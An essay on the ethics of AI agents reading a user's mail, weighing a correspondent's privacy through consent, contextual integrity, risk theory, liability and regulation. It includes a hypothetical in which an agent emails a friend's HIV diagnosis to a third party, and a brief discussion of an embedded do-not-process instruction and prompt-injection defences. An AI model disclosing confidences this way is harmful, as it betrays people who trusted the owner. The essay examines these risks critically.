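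This reply does little for Ana, because it concerns people who share information about themselves, and an agent in a mailbox mostly handles what other people wrote. Munch and Mainz consider it obviously wrong to share other people's protected information. That seems too sweeping, since friends regularly pass on each other's news and often mean well. In *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) survey how one person's privacy depends on what others disclose. Reviewing the article in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, Natalie Ram explains their term "passthrough", which includes cases where Alice passes information about Bob to an observer. Ram adds that the law mostly doesn't protect people in Bob's position.

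When Ana presses "Allow", she lets an agent read Ben's message, lets a company process it, lets the agent act towards Ben, and exposes him to the risk of a security breach. A good argument for allowing one of these may not support allowing the others.

### Letting an agent read the message

Ana's best argument is that a recipient is allowed to use what she has received. People who write letters expect the recipient to reread, file and search them, and perhaps to have someone read them aloud. Permission also covers details that the person giving it never thought about. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, a patient who agrees to a blood test has permitted the clinician to use a syringe made in Scotland, even if the patient doesn't know where it was made. Ana could argue that her choice of reading software is such a detail.

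The main objection comes from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information flows respect privacy when they fit the norms of their setting. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) explains that these norms depend on the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and on the rule governing its transmission. When Ben tells Ana about his divorce, the usual rule between friends is that she may know but shouldn't spread it. Software that searches her mail on her own computer and finds a flight number doesn't clearly add a new recipient, but software that sends the mail to a company may.

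Register and colleagues also distinguish weak access, in which a system acquires information, from strong access, in which someone perceives or understands it. They leave open whether an AI agent could have strong access. If it can't, an agent that reads Ben's email and keeps nothing harms him only through what follows, such as a person seeing the contents or a program using them in a decision.

Keeping everything on Ana's computer would not remove every worry. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* asks whether people would want to talk to friends through their friends' AI even if it ran locally with perfect privacy, since a summary could lead a friend to misunderstand or ignore something important. Such mistakes do harm a friendship, but Ana might also misread Ben's email when she is tired, and nobody thinks she needs his permission to read it then.

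Ana's argument is weaker when an agent studies the whole mailbox. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* notes that an agent may infer from old messages who knows what, who replies fastest and who is likely to comply with a request. The agent could use the emails Ben sent Ana to build a profile of how readily he complies, which he never agreed to share. Unlike the origin of a syringe, that profile could change how people treat him.

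### Letting a company process it

Ana could always have pasted Ben's texts into ChatGPT herself, and defenders of the Apple Messages plugin have compared it to taking a screenshot. Sataua notes that the plugin gives ChatGPT access to messages without anyone having to copy and paste them. Someone who pastes three messages a week shares about 150 a year, having looked at each one, while a single plugin search may cover thousands.

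Ana may be entitled to paste some of Ben's messages into ChatGPT but not others. She can easily justify asking it to explain a medical term Ben used, but it is harder to justify uploading his biopsy result, with his name attached, just to improve the wording of a reply. A defender could argue that quantity alone can't make the difference, so Ana may share all the messages if she may share any one of them, but that argument would fail if some messages are off limits even individually. A search of all the messages includes the confidences Ana would have left out, so the comparison with screenshots works only for owners who would have uploaded everything anyway.

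One argument is that people who confide in someone knowingly accept the risk that the person will talk. American search law relies heavily on this idea. Ram writes that key doctrines of the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, encourage the government to exploit the ways people's privacy depends on each other. By this argument, Ben accepted the risk that an agent would disclose his message when he pressed "Send".

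But people can accept a risk without permitting the harm. Someone who walks home at night knows they might be robbed, but hasn't given a robber permission. Search law also concerns a different question, whether the police may use what a suspect's friend tells them. Even if they may, the friend may still have betrayed a confidence by telling them.

The argument has some merit. A person who tells a secret to 200 people in a group chat has less reason to complain if it gets out than someone who tells a single friend. But Ben may have confided in Ana because he judged her to be discreet, and he had no chance to judge her provider. People who share a house accept that a housemate may invite visitors, but they can object if they are home when a stranger arrives. Ben has no such chance to object, because he isn't present when an agent opens an email from him.

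The argument is weakest for old messages. *The Scope of Consent* describes someone who agrees to a kiss. The other person then leaves the room, returns twenty years later and claims that the permission still holds, which hardly anyone would accept. An email that Ben sent Ana in 2012 is similar, because he could have foreseen that she might gossip or lose her laptop, but not that she would connect an AI agent to her mailbox.

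**Custom.** Ana might also argue that everyone now knows software handles email, so people who write to her accept it. Koh rejected a legal version of this argument in the Gmail case. Silence can count as consent, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and everybody understands what saying nothing will mean. But nobody has asked Ben, and he can refuse only by no longer writing to Ana. Custom also can't show that people accept something they can't see, such as a friend's Messages plugin.

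A better version of the argument does not rely on consent. Nissenbaum's theory allows that a new norm may be an improvement even if nobody agreed to it. As Register and colleagues describe it, her test involves first identifying where a new practice breaks existing norms, then assessing how the change affects the purposes of the setting (such as the patient's wellbeing in medicine), the interests of individuals and wider social aims.

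An agent that helps Ana answer her friends could pass this test, even if a company briefly processes their messages. A company that trains a model on Ben's emails would find it harder to pass, since training does nothing for his friendship with Ana. European regulators drew a similar line for silent parties, whose data a banking app may process to serve its customer but not for much else. A weakness of the test is that it doesn't settle who does the weighing, and the people most likely to do it, Ana and her provider, are the ones who benefit.

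### Letting the agent act towards the sender

Ana may write to Ben and may ask someone to write for her, so she can usually ask an agent to do it. But she can't permit the agent to do anything to him that she has no right to do herself. If it would be wrong for her to pressure Ben into lending money, it would also be wrong for her agent to do so, and her approval of the app only makes it easier to hold her responsible. Her right to use the mail she receives has no bearing on what the agent may write to him.

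Delegation can also mislead Ben about who is writing. He has little reason to mind if Ana's agent confirms a dinner in her name. But if it comforts him for a week after his father's death and he believes he is talking to her, he may feel deceived when he finds out, however kind the messages were. This differs from the long-standing practice of having assistants draft letters for other people to sign, because the signer usually read the letter first, and few people would let an assistant handle a whole friendship for them.

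Ben's own consent is easier to get when the agent messages him than when it only reads, because it is already in contact with him. It can identify itself as an AI agent in its first message, and he can ask to hear from Ana instead.

### Exposing the sender to a risk

Ana exposes Ben to the risk of a leak even if her agent never leaks anything. Philosophers disagree about whether, and why, that alone could wrong him. On one view, which *Risk Ethics* calls actualism, whether a risky act is right depends on what actually happens. An engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing therefore acts rightly if the bridge holds. But people can't use this view to decide what to do beforehand, and it would make Ana's choice right or wrong by luck.

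Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would make ordinary life impossible. Ana would need Ben's consent to drive past his building or fry food in the flat below his, because both put him at a small risk. Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, considers how drastically an unqualified right not to be put at risk would restrict people's freedom to act.

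*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two ways around this "Paralysis Problem". One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The other is to let people infringe the right against risk imposition as long as they compensate anyone they put at risk. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and AI agents are a good example of these problems.

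Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of a leak per year, and ten of Ben's friends have agents that each carry an independent 0.5% chance a year. Each agent is below the threshold, but the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or almost 5% a year. Over ten years it is about 39%. The real probabilities are unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes express partly known probabilities as an interval, such as a 10% to 40% chance of rain. For a personal agent, a realistic interval could easily span the threshold.

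Compensating people for exposure alone would be even stranger. Ana might owe each of 500 correspondents a few cents a year, and she would need their bank details to pay them, which could expose them further.

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, tries to explain why imposing a risk needs justification even when no harm follows. On this account, imposing a risk affects a person's interest in autonomy, not only their safety. A Jotwell review of the article stresses that the victim's distress can't be what makes the risk wrong, since distress is a separate effect. Ana's agent may affect Ben's autonomy in this way. Before she connected it, he could tell something to her alone. Now he can't, even if nobody ever attacks the agent and he never learns that it exists. Ana can fairly answer that email was never perfectly private, so she has made that option worse rather than taken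 it away.

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. This right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic is a plausible example, because most people endangered by other drivers also benefit from roads.

Agents meet this condition for some correspondents better than for others. If Ben has an agent too, he and Ana expose each other to similar risks and both save time. If he doesn't, he may get little more than quicker replies. If he is hiding from a violent former partner, a leak of his address could harm him far more than Ana's agent could help him. Adding up everyone's gains and losses would hide this, because many owners' saved hours could outweigh one person's danger. Reviews of clinical trials are stricter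 and require each participant's own benefits to outweigh that participant's risks.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends asking who faces a risk, who benefits and who decides. Ana does all three, so she has some reason to be careful. The provider benefits and makes most of the decisions, but the secrets at stake belong to other people. Ben only faces the risk, unless he gains something from Ana's use of the agent.

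Oberdiek's later book *Imposing Risk* gives a contractualist account of when risks are permissible. Contractualists ask which principles people could justify to one another. Ben could hardly object to a principle that allowed carefully limited agents, since he might want one himself. But he could object to a principle that let Ana give an agent access to her whole mailbox and permission to send email when read-only access to one folder would be enough. Whether Ana may impose the risk therefore depends much more on which precautions she has skipped than on whether she has accepted the risk to herself.

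### A friend's diagnosis in an old thread

In 2015 Ben emailed Ana that he had HIV and asked her not to tell anyone. He mentioned it in a long thread about a camping trip, because he needed to keep his medication cool. Eleven years later, Ana connects an agent to her mailbox and asks it for the name of the campsite.

Ana has kept her promise if the agent runs on her own computer, finds the name and saves nothing else, because nobody new has learned about the diagnosis. Munch and Mainz cite Nissenbaum's example of friends who share intimate information in the expectation that neither will disclose it publicly, and a local search like Ana's involves no such disclosure.

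The case is harder to decide if the agent sends the thread to a company's server. Ana can say that she hasn't told anyone, just as she didn't tell anyone by leaving the email with her mail service for eleven years. This argument is convincing if the provider deletes the text after answering and no employee sees it. It is much less convincing if the agent saves a note that Ben has HIV, or if staff can read the conversation.

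Ana may not know which of these is true. Munch and Mainz adopt a principle from the philosopher Renée Bolinger that facts can affect a person's duties only if that person could in principle find them out. Ana can know what Ben asked of her, and she can check the provider's published settings. She can't inspect its servers, so it would be unfair to blame her for a hidden flaw in them, but the provider can inspect them and doesn't have that excuse.

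Now suppose Carla is planning this year's trip and asks Ana's agent whether anyone has medical needs. The agent finds the old thread and emails her about Ben's HIV. Carla has a good reason to ask, and Ben might have told her himself, but the agent has broken Ana's promise. Ana's permission to send email has no bearing on whether the agent should have sent that one.

Could Ana have guessed what Ben would accept? In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people in the United States to judge messages that passed on private information in 60 situations. Each situation had nine versions of the message, which differed in how much detail they gave and how clearly they identified the person concerned. In one situation, the message was about a survivor of domestic violence, and the versions ranged from "a friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine" to one that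 gave the survivor's name and the place where she attended a meeting. Participants judged the messages as the sender, the recipient or the person concerned. Some imagined that a human had sent the message, and others that an AI agent had.

An agent's involvement made people less tolerant of identifying details, though it didn't make them reject sharing in general. The researchers estimated that people accepted about 72% of messages about someone other than the sender when the message didn't identify that person. When the message fully identified the person, the estimate was 25% among people with a relatively low need for privacy and 15% among those with a relatively high one. By this evidence, if Ana's agent answered at all, it should have told Carla only that someone in the group needed a cool place for medication.

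The study found no reliable difference between senders and the people concerned in their overall willingness to accept disclosure. That gives Ana some support, because it suggests that owners aren't simply careless with other people's secrets. But two people in the same role and situation agreed on only 59% of the versions on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random. Ana may therefore have a fair idea of what most people would accept and still be wrong about Ben. Guo and colleagues argue that an agent's user should not be the only authority on such boundaries.

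These results are limited because the researchers chose situations in which sharing broke a privacy norm, participants only imagined those situations, and the questions were about messages to other people, not processing by a company. When Guo and colleagues compared each version separately, they also found no significant effect of AI on the people whose information was at stake.

The risk of a compromise remains even if the agent never contacts Carla. Because Ana knows about this confidence and has Ben's address, she can simply ask him, delete the message or move it out of the agent's reach. Asking Ben about one secret takes a minute, even though she couldn't ask thousands of correspondents about every email. If she can't exclude the thread and Ben says no, she shouldn't connect that mailbox. The case is harder if Ana has forgotten the confidence, because she can't ask about it and only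 a cautious design or narrower access would protect Ben.

### Costs that the owner doesn't pay

A simple calculation shows how an externality can distort Ana's decision. Let b be the value of the agent to Ana over a year, c the expected cost to her of its failures, and e the expected cost to each of her n correspondents. Ana gains from the agent if

b > c,

but she and her correspondents together gain only if

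b > c + n × e.

Suppose b is $100, c is $20 and Ana has 500 correspondents. Ana gains $80 whether e is 10 cents or 50 cents, so she connects the agent. If e is 10 cents, the others lose $50 in total and everyone together is $30 better off. If e is 50 cents, the others lose $250 and everyone together is $170 worse off. These figures are invented, but a difference of a few cents per person could decide whether an agent does more good than harm, and Ana has no financial reason to find out how much the others lose.

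Ben also has less reason to be cautious as agents spread. If the agents of five friends can already read about his divorce, he protects little by keeping it from a sixth. He may then see no point in holding back and connect his own mailbox, which exposes his other correspondents. Each person's decision can be sensible for them and still leave everyone with less privacy than they would have chosen together.

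In a 2011 passage that Munch and Mainz quote, Mark MacCarthy argued that refusing to share data does not protect people from economic harm once enough others agree to share theirs. He concluded that informed consent would not by itself make a practice with this effect legitimate, and that the harm, if substantial, might justify restricting individual choice.

Some effects on other people are benefits. An agent might warn Ana that a message in Ben's name is a forgery, and she could then tell him that someone has taken over his account. For some correspondents, e could be negative. An externality is therefore a reason to make someone account for the effects on others, but not in itself a reason to ban agents.

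### Notice and refusal

The closest substitute for Ben's consent is to tell him about the agent and let him object. He could then phone Ana about anything private, or ask her to exclude his messages from what the agent can read. Telling him would also restore some of the choice at issue in Oberdiek's account of risk, because he would at least know when he was no longer writing to Ana alone.

Notices would work best in small numbers. If Ben has 100 correspondents and 30 of them use agents, he could receive 30 notices and would probably read only the first few. Ram quotes Barocas and Levy, who warn that people can scarcely make decisions that protect their own privacy, so it makes little sense to "further burden our individual choices" with everyone else's interests. Refusing can also attract attention. Barocas and Levy use the term "adverse inference" for when someone's silence looks suspicious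 because most people disclose. If nearly everyone else accepts agents and Ben refuses, Ana may wonder what he is hiding.

Ben could try to refuse without Ana's help by adding an instruction to his emails for AI agents not to process them. Few people would blame him for such a mild form of self-defence. But if Ana's agent is well made, it might ignore the instruction, because a good defence against prompt injection stops an agent from obeying instructions in a stranger's email. A do-not-process mark that the mail service enforced before giving the agent the message would be more reliable.

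### A duty of care

A duty of care doesn't depend on what Ben knows. In Healey's example, a patient consents to either of two operations. The surgeon may still have a duty to choose the one that seems better for the patient, and would wrong the patient by choosing the other. A provider could likewise owe people care whether or not they had agreed to anything. For Ben, that might mean narrow permissions by default, prompt repairs and a warning if someone steals his messages.

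Ana would also owe care, in proportion to what she can know and do. She can deny her agent access to a folder of confidences and read a message before the agent sends it. Some owners already have stricter duties because of their work. Holland & Hart advises law firms to treat AI that can access messages on lawyers' devices as a technology the firm governs, not as a personal convenience.

*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) proposes a stronger duty for companies that collect and process personal information. It would forbid them to profit at the expense of people who trust them, much as the law forbids lawyers and guardians to do so. This duty probably couldn't extend fully to correspondents. If Ana's agent is helping her negotiate the rent with Ben, her landlord, it can't be loyal to both of them. But the provider could still handle Ben's data carefully and not use it for its own ends.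 Such care is usually compatible with loyalty to the owner, and a provider that treated loyalty to Ana as its only duty could justify exploiting everyone she writes to.

A duty of care is hard to enforce because Ben seldom knows when someone has been careless. Without enforcement, a provider's only reasons to be careful are conscience and reputation.

### Liability

Liability would help enforce the duty by making someone pay when Ben is harmed. It also avoids the odd result of compensating everyone who was merely exposed to risk, because payment is due only after harm occurs.

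The owner, Ana, is the obvious person to sue because she chose the agent, benefits from it and is easy to find. But she may have no money, and she can't repair the software. Making her pay for every leak would also give her a reason not to report one. It seems fair to make her pay for harm she could have prevented, such as when she ignored a clear warning or told the agent to send messages she hadn't checked.

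For flaws in the agent itself, the provider is the better choice because it can prevent many failures at once and spread the cost over its customers. If leaks cause $2 million of harm a year to the correspondents of a million owners, the provider can cover it by charging each owner $2 a year. The price of the agent then includes some of the cost of harm to other people, which Ana's calculation left out.

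What Ben would have to prove depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, he would have to show that the provider was careless, and most of the evidence would be in its logs. Under strict liability, he would only have to show that the agent caused the harm. Strict liability would suit correspondents better, since they can neither inspect the agent nor bargain over its price. But it could make providers withdraw useful features or refuse customers with sensitive mail. It would also be hard to apply to an agent like OpenClaw that people run at home, because a volunteer may have written the software and a company may supply the model.

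Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this kind of difficulty the "many hands" problem in *Regulating AI Agents*. Several companies develop and deploy an agent, so responsibility is fragmented among them. A correspondent like Ben shouldn't have to work out which company was at fault. The law could let him claim from the company that offered the agent to Ana. That company could then recover the money from the model's developer, or from Ana if she was reckless.

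Even this wouldn't help if Ben couldn't identify the agent. Suppose he told four friends that he has HIV, each friend uses an agent from a different provider, and the diagnosis appears online. Each provider can say that the leak probably came from one of the others. If he does win, money may make up for what he lost to a forged invoice, but it can't undo the disclosure of his diagnosis to an employer.

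### Collective rules

Legislators and regulators can set limits that don't require Ben to discover a leak, read a notice or sue a friend. They could ban providers from training on correspondents' messages, require agents to delete what they no longer need, or require a person to confirm any message that asks for money. These rules also fit Hansson's idea of a fair system of risk-taking, because people who never use an agent can have a say in them as citizens.

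Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES* calls on AI companies to process data on the user's device by default, and in a private cloud when that isn't possible. The group wants these protections to cover everyone who deals with an agent's user. It also demands that data a user offers to an agent be accessible "to the user alone" and safe from subpoenas. These measures would protect Ben from the provider and the police, but not from Ana's misuse of the agent. A complete ban on subpoenas could also keep him from getting the logs he needs to prove a claim.

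Existing law wasn't designed for this. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, but that most of its substantive obligations apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which many agents may not be. Those obligations have also been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act doesn't adequately protect contextual integrity when an agent moves between someone's personal and professional life. An agent that learned about Ben's HIV from a camping thread and mentioned it in an email to his employer would be an extreme case of this.

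A general rule that suits most people may also be too weak for a journalist's source and needlessly strict for two friends planning a holiday, so good rules would allow Ben to ask for more protection and Ana to agree. Rules for providers would have less effect on agents that owners run themselves. If Ana ran her own agent, Ben would still depend mainly on her care and on her willingness to tell him if something went wrong.
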